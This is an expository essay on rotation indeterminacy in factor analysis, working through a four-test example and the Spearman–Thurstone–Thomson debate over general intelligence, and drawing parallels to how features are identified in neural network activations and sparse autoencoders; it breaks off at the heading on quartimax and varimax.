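# Rotation indeterminacy in factor analysis and its lessons for features in neural networks

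## Why a factor model fits equally well after rotation

Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses a small number of hidden variables, called factors, to explain the correlations among many measurements. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study mental tests. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a factor analyst tries to explain that pattern with a few underlying abilities. Biologists, marketing researchers and economists now use the method too.

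Correlations determine which space the factors span, but not where the axes of that space lie. An analyst can rotate the axes, so that "verbal ability" and "arithmetical ability" become "general ability" and "a leaning towards words over numbers", and the new factors reproduce every correlation exactly as well as the old ones did. Statisticians call this rotation indeterminacy. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who asks, if the factors rotate freely, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Most psychologists have responded by choosing the rotation that gives the simplest pattern, and since the 1930s they have argued about whether the resulting factors are real.

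Researchers who study neural networks now face the same question. A layer of a network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its activation. The researchers look for directions in activation space that match recognisable properties of the input, and they call those properties features. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), a study of a network that matches images with captions, makes the link to factor analysis explicit. Training fixes such a network's output vectors only up to an unknown linear map, so an interpretation of any single axis is fragile unless a further assumption fixes the rotation. Whether the chosen axes are a discovery or a convention depends on what that assumption is and whether it is true.

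### The model

Suppose that every pupil in a large group takes p tests. The factor model for one pupil's scores is

x = Λf + e.

Here x is the column of the pupil's p scores, each measured from the group's average. The column f holds the pupil's m factor scores, the amounts of each hidden ability that the pupil has, with m smaller than p. Λ is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each entry, called a loading, measures how strongly one test depends on one factor. The column e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, note that e combines measurement error with any ability that only one test draws on. Nobody can separate the two if each pupil sits the tests only once.

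To get from the model to correlations takes a few assumptions. The factors have mean zero and variance one, and for the moment they are uncorrelated with each other. The leftovers in e also have mean zero. They are uncorrelated with the factors and, crucially, with one another, so that their covariance matrix Ψ has entries only on its diagonal. Writing E for the average over pupils and a raised T for the transpose of a matrix, the covariance of the scores is

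E[xxᵀ] = ΛE[ffᵀ]Λᵀ + ΛE[feᵀ] + E[efᵀ]Λᵀ + E[eeᵀ] = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

The two middle terms are zero because factors and leftovers are uncorrelated, and ΛE[ffᵀ]Λᵀ reduces to ΛΛᵀ because E[ffᵀ] is the identity matrix. Since Ψ is diagonal, the covariance between two different tests comes entirely from ΛΛᵀ. If the scores are standardised to variance one, covariances are correlations, so the correlation between two different tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor.

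In a simple example with four tests, two are verbal (vocabulary and reading) and two are arithmetical (addition and fractions). Each verbal test has loadings of 0.7 on the first factor and 0.4 on the second, and each arithmetical test has loadings of 0.7 and −0.4. All four tests depend equally on the first factor, so it looks like general ability. The second factor contrasts the two kinds of test, so a pupil who is high on it does better with words than with numbers. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65, and so do the two arithmetical tests. A verbal test and an arithmetical test correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.33. The factors account for 0.65 of each test's variance, which leaves 0.35 for e.

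### Turning the axes

Let Q be any orthogonal matrix with m rows and columns, which means that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q turns the axes of the factor space, and may flip some of them, but keeps them at right angles and leaves their scale alone. Now replace the loadings Λ by ΛQ and the factor scores f by Qᵀf. The covariance becomes

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

which is what it was before. The rotated factors are still uncorrelated and still have variance one. Even the part of each pupil's scores that comes from the factors stays put, because ΛQQᵀf = Λf.

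In the example, an analyst might turn the axes by 45°, making the new factors the sum and difference of the old ones, each divided by √2. (Strictly, this is a turn plus a change of sign on one axis, which an orthogonal matrix also allows.) A verbal test's loadings become (0.7 + 0.4)/√2 and (0.7 − 0.4)/√2, or about 0.78 and 0.21. An arithmetical test's loadings are 0.21 and 0.78. There is no longer a factor for general ability, only a mostly verbal factor and a mostly arithmetical one, independent of each other. A psychologist who saw only this solution would describe the pupils' abilities differently. Yet the correlations are still 0.78² + 0.21² = 0.65 and 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 = 0.33, apart from rounding.

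In *The Vectors of Mind*, an address presenting factor analysis with several factors, the American psychologist Thurstone (1934) offered a picture that makes this less surprising. Each test is an arrow in the factor space, with its loadings as coordinates. The correlation between two tests is the scalar product of their arrows, so it depends only on the arrows' lengths and the angle between them. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates but leaves the lengths and angles, and therefore the correlations, the same. Thurstone compared the analyst to a physicist, who may describe a movement by one arrow or resolve it along x, y and z axes, whichever is convenient.

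With m factors, the matrix Q has m² entries. The requirement QQᵀ = I imposes m(m+1)/2 separate conditions on them, because QQᵀ is symmetric, which leaves m(m−1)/2 free choices. With two factors, the only free choice is the angle of rotation. Three factors leave three free choices, and ten leave 45.

Rotation is also the only freedom left in the loadings once Ψ is known. Anderson and Rubin prove that if two tables of loadings L and Λ satisfy LLᵀ = ΛΛᵀ, and the columns of Λ are linearly independent, then L = ΛQ for some orthogonal Q. Multiplying both sides of the first equation on the right by L(LᵀL)⁻¹ gives L = ΛB, with B = ΛᵀL(LᵀL)⁻¹. Multiplying the same equation on the right by L(LᵀL)⁻¹ and on the left by its transpose gives I = BᵀB, so B is orthogonal.

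The proviso about Ψ matters in the example because four tests are too few to determine the leftover variances. The tests give ten equations, one for each distinct variance and covariance. The two-factor model has eight loadings and four leftover variances, less one for the free angle, which makes eleven unknowns. If the leftover variances of the two verbal tests were 0.25 and about 0.43, instead of 0.35 each, a different pair of factors would reproduce the same correlations, and no rotation would turn it into the first pair. The comparison here therefore holds every leftover variance at 0.35. Real studies avoid this problem by using more tests, though the free angle remains however many they use. Anderson and Rubin's sufficient condition for determining Ψ requires at least 2m + 1 tests for m factors, so five for two factors.

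If the factors are Gaussian, an analyst can't do better by looking at the whole distribution of scores instead of just the correlations, because a cloud of uncorrelated Gaussian factor scores is perfectly round and looks the same from every angle. Rohe and Zeng point to a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, which shows that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this property. Independent factors with any other distribution leave some trace of their axes in the shape of the cloud, but an analyst who uses only the correlations discards it.

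### Letting the factors correlate

So far the axes have stayed at right angles. Psychologists call such factors orthogonal. Many of them find it implausible that abilities should be uncorrelated, and they allow oblique factors, whose axes may stand at other angles. The algebra barely changes. Let A be any invertible m × m matrix, and take ΛA as the new loadings and A⁻¹f as the new factor scores. The new factors have the covariance matrix Φ = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ, and the scores have the covariance

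(ΛA)Φ(ΛA)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

Psychologists call this a rotation as well, although the axes now move independently of one another.

Oblique axes suit the four tests because the arrows for the two verbal tests coincide, as do the arrows for the two arithmetical tests. The two pairs are about 59.5° apart. If one axis runs through each pair, every test has a loading of √0.65, or about 0.81, on its own factor and exactly zero on the other. The correlation between the two factors is the cosine of the angle between the axes, 0.33/0.65, or about 0.51.

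The table shows the three solutions side by side. The last row is for a pupil who, in the first solution, is one standard deviation above average in general ability and half a standard deviation towards the verbal side.

| | General and contrast | Turned by 45° | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of each verbal test | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.81, 0 |
| Loadings of each arithmetical test | 0.70, −0.40 | 0.21, 0.78 | 0, 0.81 |
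| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of two tests of the same kind | 0.490 + 0.160 = 0.65 | 0.605 + 0.045 = 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Correlation of a verbal and an arithmetical test | 0.490 − 0.160 = 0.33 | 0.165 + 0.165 = 0.33 | 0.65 × 0.508 = 0.33 |
| One pupil's factor scores | 1.00, 0.50 | 1.06, 0.35 | 1.12, 0.62 |

In all three columns, the factors contribute 0.9 to this pupil's score on each verbal test and 0.5 to the score on each arithmetical one. So however many pupils are tested, the results can't show whether this pupil's arithmetical ability is 0.35 or 0.62 standard deviations above average, or whether there is no such ability, only a general one with a tilt towards one kind of test.

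Oblique rotation leaves more to choose. The matrix A has m² entries, and requiring each factor to have variance one imposes only m constraints, so m² − m free choices remain. That is two choices for two factors (the direction of each axis) and 90 for ten. An analyst can make these choices by requiring certain loadings to be zero. Browne (2001), in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, notes that m − 1 zero loadings in each column are enough to fix an oblique solution, given some technical conditions. Across m columns, that makes m² − m zeros, which matches the number of free choices. With two factors, one zero per column is enough. The oblique solution above has two per column, so it is the only one with its zeros in those places.

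A solution with many zero loadings is not necessarily the true one. If the analyst knew beforehand that arithmetic tests make no use of verbal ability, they could set those loadings to zero, and the correlations would determine the rest of the solution. Sturma, in *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, gives a textbook case with five socio-economic measurements and two uncorrelated factors. Given which loadings are zero, the correlations determine all the others up to a change of sign. In exploratory work, the analyst doesn't know which loadings are zero. They look for a solution with many zeros because it is simple, and they need a separate argument that the simple solution is the true one.

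To get a definite answer, estimation procedures usually require uncorrelated factors and a diagonal ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ. The general-and-contrast solution meets both conditions, so a program that follows this convention would report it first for these four tests, but that is no reason to prefer it to its rotations. *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016), a medical application of factor analysis, calls such restrictions arbitrary, which is why analysts rotate the factors after estimation. The choice of rotation matters because researchers name factors by their large loadings. In an example from *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* (2024), if several questionnaire items about anxiety load heavily on one factor, the researcher may call it an anxiety dimension. Rotating the axes changes which loadings are large, and therefore changes the names.

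### From tests to neurons

The same model can be applied to a neural network by treating inputs as pupils and neuron values as test scores. Each input, such as a word in its context, produces an activation, which is a list with one value for each neuron.

| Factor analysis of tests | Analysis of a network's activations |
|---|---|
| Person | Input |
| Test | Neuron, or one coordinate of the activation |
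| Factor | Feature |
| A factor's column of loadings | Direction in activation space |
| Factor score | Feature activation: how strongly the feature is present in one input |

Factor analysis can also be applied to neural networks in a second way, which is easy to confuse with this one. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) treats whole AI models as the persons and measurements of their behaviour as the tests, so its factors describe how models differ from one another. The table above covers only one network, and the factors describe what varies inside it from one input to the next.

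*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies the unmodified factor model to activations. It divides the activation spaces of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, into as many as 32,000 regions and fits a separate ten-factor model in each. By the count above, each region's factor model has 45 free angles. Shafran and colleagues give the same proof with ΛQ and accept that, within a region, the subspace spanned by the factors has meaning but no single column of loadings does.

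Shafran and colleagues still interpreted the individual columns. Researchers can name a factor from the tests that load on it because they know what a vocabulary test, for example, measures. Neurons have no such labels, so Shafran and colleagues used the factor scores instead. For each factor, they collected the 12 pieces of text with the highest scores and the 12 with the lowest, and had a language model describe the pattern at each end. They had checked the model's labels against those of graduate students. Both the model and the students could answer "no pattern", but they rarely did. Yet these axes fit no better than infinitely many others in the same subspace. So a direction that people can readily describe may be one of many such directions, and its readability is weak evidence that the network uses that one.

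The choice of axes does matter to anyone who wants to read a property off one or two numbers. In the four-test example, the gap between a pupil's verbal and arithmetical results depends only on the contrast factor in the first solution, but on two factors in the other solutions. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, make this point for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into fewer numbers and rebuilds them with a linear map. Rotating its internal coordinates does not change the activations it rebuilds. A linear classifier that reads all the coordinates also does as well as before, but one that reads only a few may fail, because the rotation can spread what was in one coordinate over many.

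Gupte and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for a result they found in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its learned units is called a latent. They repeatedly retrained the small language model Pythia-160M on its own output and adapted a sparse autoencoder to each new version. The adapted autoencoders rebuilt the activations nearly as well as those for a control model trained on real text. Classifiers that read every latent also recovered, but those restricted to the best one, two or five latents did not. In Gemma-2-2B the effect varied from layer to layer, which is consistent with the argument, since it implies only that such a loss can happen.

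The proof of rotation indeterminacy does not carry over unchanged to sparse autoencoders, which differ from factor models in two ways. First, a factor analyst wants fewer factors than tests, while a sparse autoencoder has many more latents than the activation has coordinates. Second, rotation changes how well a sparse autoencoder scores on its training objective. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual objective as the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. For an input with latent values 1 and 0, that sum is 1. After a 45° rotation the values are 0.71 and 0.71, and the sum is 1.41. A factor analyst fits the model first and looks for a simple rotation afterwards, but a sparse autoencoder's objective favors few active latents during the fit itself. Some sets of axes therefore score better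 than others, though a better score does not show that the network has features along those axes.

The correspondence in the bottom row of the table is also loose. A sparse autoencoder calculates its latents' values exactly from the activation, but factor scores are uncertain because p test results cannot determine m factors and p leftovers all at once. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, stresses that this uncertainty remains even after the analyst has settled the rotation. In the four-test example, the best linear estimate of general ability correlates with the factor itself at about 0.92, and the best estimate of the contrast at only 0.80. Peeters shows that the uncertainty disappears as the number of measurements grows without limit, which helps when fitting factor models to activations with thousands of coordinates.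 More measurements do not settle the rotation, because the number of free choices, m(m−1)/2, depends only on the number of factors.

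## Spearman's general intelligence and Thurstone's primary abilities

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists argued over which solution to problems like the four-test example describes the human mind. The English psychologist Charles Spearman held that one general ability enters into every mental task, while Thurstone, in Chicago, held that there are several distinct abilities. Both men worked from the same kind of table, in which nearly every correlation between mental tests is positive.

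### One factor for six subjects

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman examined 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school that sent its pupils to Harrow, and 26 adults. He measured how finely they could distinguish pitches, shades of grey or weights, and compared the results with several estimates of intelligence, such as examination rank and a reputation for common sense. This table shows the correlations for the preparatory school.

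| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

The correlations decrease almost without exception from left to right and from top to bottom. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy, and a single factor would produce it. If the subjects have only one factor in common, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings on it, so a subject with a high loading has high correlations across its row. Loadings of 0.96, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.65, in the order of the table, reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06.

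Spearman also wanted to know whether what the sensory tests have in common is the same as what the estimates of intelligence have in common. He took the average correlation between the two groups of measurements and divided it by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. The result should be 1 if a single factor accounts for all the correlations. For pitch and music on one side and four estimates of intelligence on the other, Spearman got 1.04 by this formula and 0.96 by another, and used the mean, 1.00.

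To check the reasoning, Spearman had a man and a woman shoot at a target of numbered bands. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and the man's with the woman's at 0.52. The formula gave 1.00, which was correct, since both had aimed at the same series of bands. This shows that the formula gives 1 when there is a common cause, but not that a result of 1 requires a common cause.

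Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". His wording allows for more than one such function, which his followers usually did not. He also reported an exception in which two Latin exercises and two French ones gave 0.86 instead of 1, so each pair shared something that the other lacked.

A single factor leaves no choice of rotation, because an analyst can only reverse the sign of its axis. Whether one factor is enough to explain a table of correlations is therefore a question of fact, apart from sampling error. Rotation becomes a problem when the table requires more than one factor.

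### Fifty-seven tests

By the 1920s, Spearman's school was checking for a single factor with tetrad differences. If a single factor explains the correlations among four tests, r₁₂r₃₄ should equal r₁₃r₂₄, because both are the product of the same four loadings. In Spearman's own table, the three such products for classics, French, English and mathematics are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close for so few boys. The four-test example fails this check badly. If tests 1 and 2 are verbal and 3 and 4 arithmetical, r₁₂r₃₄ is 0.65², or 0.42, and r₁₃r₂₄ is 0.33², or 0.11.

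In his 1933 address, Thurstone pointed out that a tetrad difference is a two-by-two determinant from the correlation table. If all the tetrad differences are zero, the table has rank one, provided its diagonal holds only the part of each test's variance that the common factors explain. The more general question is what rank the table has. Thurstone thought real batteries seldom met the single-factor condition unless the psychologist had picked tests that would meet it or thrown out those that didn't. Several batteries could also each meet the condition while a mixture of their tests did not, which left it unclear which battery's factor was the general one. Spearman took perceptual tests as the reference. Thurstone replied that this choice was "statistically arbitrary", since verbal or arithmetical ability would do equally well.

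One of Thurstone's cases was a set of twenty tests that the psychologist William Brown had used to support Spearman. Brown's colleague Stephenson had calculated about fifteen thousand tetrad differences for it. Thurstone found that the correlation table needed two factors and that the tests fell into two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual. Brown had identified one cluster with general intelligence and treated the rest as a remainder. The rank of the table and the angle between the clusters do not change with rotation, so Thurstone and Brown could agree on both while disagreeing over where to put the first axis.

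Thurstone's large study followed in the spring of 1934, when 240 volunteers took 57 tests of various aspects of intelligence. *Primary mental abilities* (Thurstone, 1938) reports it in full. The resulting theory had no general factor above the primary abilities. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *L. L. Thurstone*, it had seven independent abilities, which are usually listed as space, verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, induction, perceptual speed and memory.

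But Thurstone had kept the axes at right angles, so his factors were uncorrelated and could not show that abilities go together. In the autobiographical *L. L. Thurstone*, he explains that he already knew how to use oblique axes and thought them better. Edward Thorndike and other psychologists he respected had warned him that nobody would accept them, so he published the best-fitting orthogonal solution to avoid controversy. The most famous study against Spearman found no general factor partly because of this choice of axes.

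Holzinger and Harman (1938), also at Chicago, applied a bi-factor analysis to the same correlations among Thurstone's 57 tests. This method gives every test a loading on one general factor, then sorts the tests into groups that each have their own factor. Although Holzinger and Harman worked independently of Thurstone's analysis, their group factors agreed very closely with his descriptions of the primary abilities. The groupings therefore depended little on the method, but the general factor appeared only in the bi-factor solution.

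### How the general factor comes back

The four tests are a small example of what happened. Their general factor disappears when we rotate the axes by 45°. It returns as the correlation of 0.51 between verbal and arithmetical ability when we allow the axes to be oblique.

Thurstone later treated such correlations as data. If the primary abilities correlate with one another, an analyst can apply factor analysis to them just as if they were tests, and the result is a second-order factor. In symbols, the tests follow x = Λf + e, and the correlated abilities f follow a model of their own,

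f = Γg + u,

where g is the second-order factor, Γ holds the loadings of the abilities on it, and u holds the part of each ability that is independent of g and of the other abilities. Thurstone reports that one of the second-order factors "seems to agree very well" with Spearman's. He complained that critics seized on this concession and ignored the detail that his method had added below it.

In 1957 John Schmid and John Leiman published a way of expressing both levels in terms of the tests. They substituted the second equation into the first:

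x = ΛΓg + Λu + e.

The tests now have loadings ΛΓ on the general factor. After u is rescaled to variance one, they also have loadings on a separate residual factor for each ability. All of these factors are uncorrelated. For the four tests, suppose that both abilities depend equally on g. Their correlation of 0.508 is then the square of each ability's loading on g, so that loading is 0.71. Multiplying it by each test's loading of 0.81 on its ability gives every test a loading of 0.57 on g. Each test also has a loading of 0.57 on the residual factor for its ability. Two tests of the same kind therefore correlate at 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, and two of different kinds at 0.33, as they should.

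The assumption of equal dependence is needed because two abilities have only one correlation between them, which is not enough to determine two loadings. If verbal ability were g itself, with a loading of 1, arithmetical ability would have a loading of 0.51 and the correlations would be the same. This is Brown's kind of reading, which treats one cluster as general intelligence. Three abilities have three correlations, which usually determine the three loadings. This is one reason why a second-order analysis needs a broad battery of tests.

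| Reading of the four tests | Loadings of a verbal test | Loadings of an arithmetical test | Variance that the general factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability and a contrast | 0.70 general, 0.40 contrast | 0.70 general, −0.40 contrast | 49% in every test |
| Two uncorrelated abilities | 0.78 verbal, 0.21 arithmetical | 0.21 verbal, 0.78 arithmetical | No general factor |
| Verbal ability as the general factor | 0.81 general | 0.41 general, 0.69 arithmetical | 65% in verbal tests, 17% in arithmetical ones |
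| Schmid–Leiman, equal dependence | 0.57 general, 0.57 verbal | 0.57 general, 0.57 arithmetical | 33% in every test |

All four readings fit the correlations exactly, and in all four the factors together explain 65% of the variance in each test. The share attributed to "general intelligence" ranges from zero to 65%, so a statement that g explains, say, half of the variance in a battery is incomplete without the method that produced g. But every solution has to reproduce the positive correlation of 0.33 between unlike tests. The solution with uncorrelated abilities does so through a small loading of each test on the "wrong" ability.

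### Thomson's alternative

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Godfrey Thomson (1916) accepted that Spearman's cases were consistent with a general ability, but maintained that they were equally consistent with its absence. Spearman had checked his reasoning on a case with a known common cause. Thomson instead used dice to imitate test scores with no common cause. Some throws counted towards several tests and others towards only one. No throw counted towards all of them, yet the correlations still formed a hierarchy.

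The theory later took a simpler form. Suppose that the mind contains N small independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, each contributing equally to any test that uses it. Test i uses a random fraction pᵢ of them. Its variance is then proportional to Npᵢ. Two tests have about Npᵢpⱼ bonds in common, so their correlation is

Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

This is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's model, with √pᵢ as the loading. If classics used 92% of the bonds and music 42%, they would correlate at 0.62. Spearman observed 0.63. The tetrad differences are also zero, apart from chance variation in the overlap, and Spearman's formula for comparing two groups of tests gives 1. *A Sampling Theory of Ability*, a textbook chapter that Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, points out that Spearman's criterion appears to prove there is a general factor when applied to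 cases that have none.

In Thomson's model, the total of all a person's bonds, whether or not a particular test uses them, meets the factor model's requirements for a general factor, g. The total correlates with test i at √pᵢ, and once it is held constant, the expected correlation between any two tests is zero. It is a real quantity on which people differ, but it isn't a single cause. Training that strengthened a few hundred bonds would raise the total but improve only the tests that used those bonds.

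Both theories have one factor with the same loadings, so the difference between them doesn't involve rotation. A psychologist who knew the correct axes would still not know whether the factor was one cause or a sum of many. Thomson's argument therefore raises a more fundamental problem than the dispute about rotation.

The University of Edinburgh's *Sir Godfrey Hilton Thomson (1881-1955)* describes a thirty-year debate between Thomson and Spearman. *A gaggle of g's*, a more critical history, describes the debate as rather one-sided, since Thomson and his supporters wrote most of the papers and often restated the same argument. The repetition does not undermine the algebra, and Thomson's model has lasted. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) returned to it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* and agreed that the data do not require Spearman's interpretation. They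 were responding partly to a third model, proposed by Han van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, in which abilities start out independent and become correlated because each helps the others to develop.

### Gould, Carroll and the reality of factors

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the dispute to a wide public in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused psychologists of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that they had calculated a mathematical summary of some correlations and then looked for it in the brain and the genes. He had two main arguments, and either could be right without the other.

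One of Gould's arguments was that g can't be real because it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Spearman's g appears as a strong first axis, but Thurstone could make it disappear by rotating the axes, with no loss of fit. As the table above shows, Gould was right that the loadings on g depend on this choice, but the positive correlations and the 59.5° angle between the two pairs of tests don't. It also doesn't follow that g isn't real. Suppose pupils' scores were in fact caused by one general ability and a separate leaning towards words. The rotated solutions would fit exactly as well. We can conclude from rotation only that the correlations can't identify the causes, which is weaker than concluding that there are none.

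Gould's other argument does not depend on the choice of axes. He observed that his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies had all increased over ten years. These measures would correlate strongly and produce a dominant first factor, but nobody would look for an entity behind it. Treating a general factor in test scores as a cause likewise requires evidence from outside the correlation table. Thomson's bonds are a better argument for this, because they are a serious hypothesis about test scores and also explain the pattern of the correlations.

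In a 1995 retrospective review of Gould's book, the American psychologist John Carroll argued that Gould had misunderstood what factor analysis is for. Carroll saw a factor as a hypothesis about a source of differences between people, which an analyst can test on new data, rather than something the calculation creates. In a 1993 survey, he had reanalysed more than 460 data sets using oblique rotation and the Schmid–Leiman method, and arrived at three levels: many narrow abilities, a few broad ones and a general factor at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence at the top.

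Carroll's survey is strong evidence that certain tests consistently cluster together and that the clusters correlate positively. Neither finding depends on rotation. The survey is much weaker evidence that g causes these correlations. The procedure extracts a general factor whenever abilities correlate positively, so finding one 460 times is little better evidence of a cause than finding one a few times. Bonds would produce the same hierarchy if tests of one kind shared more of them than tests of different kinds. Carroll thought the factors probably reflected physiological differences, such as the rate at which nerves fire. If he was right, that would settle the matter, but the evidence would have to come from physiology.

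In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden compared three views of what it means for a latent variable to exist. A latent variable is one that a model infers without observing it, such as a factor. An operationalist regards the factor as only a summary of the scores, a constructivist regards it as a useful invention, and a realist thinks that it exists apart from the tests and causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues argued that only realism makes sense of the factor model. The model treats the factor as the reason the tests correlate, and it allows an estimate of someone's factor score to be wrong, which presupposes a true value.

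They added that factor analysts usually compare many people on one occasion, so the data can support at most the claim that differences between people on the factor cause differences in their scores. It doesn't follow that the factor operates inside each person. If one pupil took the four tests every day for a year, that pupil's good and bad days might follow a different pattern, with no general factor or with five. A table of correlations between people therefore can't support a statement such as "she solved the problem because of her high g".

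This analysis explains why rotation troubles some psychologists more than others. An operationalist can accept all four readings in the table, because the same scores can have many summaries. A realist sees them as rival accounts of what causes the scores, at most one of which can be right. Thurstone seems to have held both views. In the address where he compared the choice of axes to a physicist's choice of coordinates, which requires no preferred rotation, he also hoped eventually to find the one position of the axes that "corresponds to independent genetic elements".

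But the argument for realism is about what the model assumes, and a model can fit well even when its assumptions are false. In Thomson's theory, the total of a person's bonds has a true value that an estimate can get wrong, and a one-factor model would fit the scores. A realist who inferred a single common cause from that fit would be mistaken.

### Factor scores that the data do not determine

Even if psychologists agreed on the axes, knew every loading exactly and accepted that the factors were real, many different sets of scores could serve as g, and the tests could not distinguish between them. The American mathematician Edwin Wilson pointed out this second indeterminacy in 1928, in a review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man*. Peeters traces its history from Wilson's review onwards.

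An analyst can estimate a person's factor score from the tests. Call the best linear estimate f̂, and let ρ be its correlation with the factor. The estimate varies less than the factor does, with variance ρ² instead of 1. To make up the difference, take any variable τ that is uncorrelated with every test and has variance 1 − ρ². It could come from a random number generator. The sum f̂ + τ has variance one and correlates with each test exactly as the factor should, so it satisfies the whole model. So does f̂ − τ. The correlation between these two versions of the factor is

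E[(f̂ + τ)(f̂ − τ)] = ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

Louis Guttman published this index in 1955 and showed that it is the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of a factor. When ρ² = 0.5, the minimum is zero, so two uncorrelated sets of scores can both fit the model perfectly, even though the estimate correlates with the factor at 0.71. Three tests, each with a loading of 0.5 on a single factor, produce this case.

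For the four tests, the general factor of the first solution has ρ = 0.92, so any two versions of it correlate at 0.70 or more. The minimum is 0.29 for the contrast factor and only 0.14 for the Schmid–Leiman general factor, even though its two versions have the same loadings. A psychologist who names a factor from its loadings may therefore be giving one name to two nearly unrelated variables.

Psychologists have never agreed on how much this matters. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it was ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that analysts should report it as a probability distribution for each person's score. Peeters agrees that analysts should report it but denies that this solves the problem, because the best estimates still don't have the properties that the model requires of factors. The disagreement depends largely on whether general ability exists independently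 of the model. If each pupil has a definite amount of it, one version of the factor is correct, but we can't tell from the tests which one. If "general ability" means only "whatever satisfies the model", no version is more correct than the others, and it is odd to speak of *the* factor.

More tests do help. With p tests that all have the loading λ on a single factor,

ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²).

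For loadings of 0.5, the minimum correlation rises from zero with three tests to 0.54 with ten, 0.94 with a hundred and 0.99 with a thousand. In the 1930s, the mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed that the indeterminate part of g vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Peeters generalizes this result to several factors, correlated or not. The result requires that the number of factors stay finite, that each factor affect a fixed share of the growing set of measurements, and that its non-zero loadings, relative to the noise, not shrink towards zero. All valid versions of each factor then converge on the estimate.

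The conditions are harder to meet in psychology than in fields where measurements are easy to collect. A thousand new tests would have to measure the same few abilities, but Thurstone had found that mixing batteries tends to bring in new factors. Peeters suggests that the factor model may therefore not suit traditional psychological surveys. He is more optimistic about very large sets of measurements, where he thinks that successfully recovering the factors justifies believing in them, even if nobody can name them. But extra measurements do not determine the rotation, so recovering the factors could support belief only in the space they span, not in one set of axes over another.

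Longer test batteries help least in determining Spearman's g if it is a second-order factor. Peeters warns that such factors are likely to remain poorly determined because they depend on a few lower factors rather than many tests. Unlimited verbal and arithmetical tests of the kind in the example would determine each pupil's two abilities exactly, but two valid versions of the general factor above them could still correlate as low as 0.35. With seven abilities that all correlated at 0.51, the minimum would be about 0.76, and further tests of the same seven abilities could not raise it.

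## Simple structure and the varimax criterion

Thurstone's reason for preferring one rotation to another was simplicity. He expected any one mental task to draw on only some of a person's abilities, so with the axes in the right place, many loadings should be zero. He called such a pattern simple structure, and in his 1947 book *Multiple-Factor Analysis* he gave five rules for recognising it. For a table with m factors, Browne lists them as follows:

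1. Each test has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Each factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several tests have a zero loading on one but not on the other.
4. If there are four or more factors, every pair has several tests with zero loadings on both.
5. For every pair of factors, few tests have non-zero loadings on both.

According to the psychologist Allen Yates, Thurstone meant only the first rule as a definition and added the others to make the position of the axes more certain. An analyst with oblique axes can always produce m − 1 zeros in each column, so only zeros beyond that number are evidence that the tests fall into a simple pattern. The second zero in each column of the oblique solution for the four tests is such evidence.

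Before computers, analysts looked for simple structure by eye. They plotted the tests as points, with one factor on the horizontal axis and another on the vertical. A test that lies on one axis has a zero loading on the other factor, so they looked for streaks of points and drew new axes along them. Then they recalculated the loadings and plotted another pair of factors. Seven factors make 21 pairs, and rotating an axis to improve one plot could make others worse, so the work took weeks or months. As Browne notes, analysts could also use what they knew about the tests. An analyst who saw two possible positions for an axis might choose the one that kept the arithmetic tests together. That could make the result more sensible, but it was then hard to tell how much of the result came from the data.

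### Quartimax and varimax

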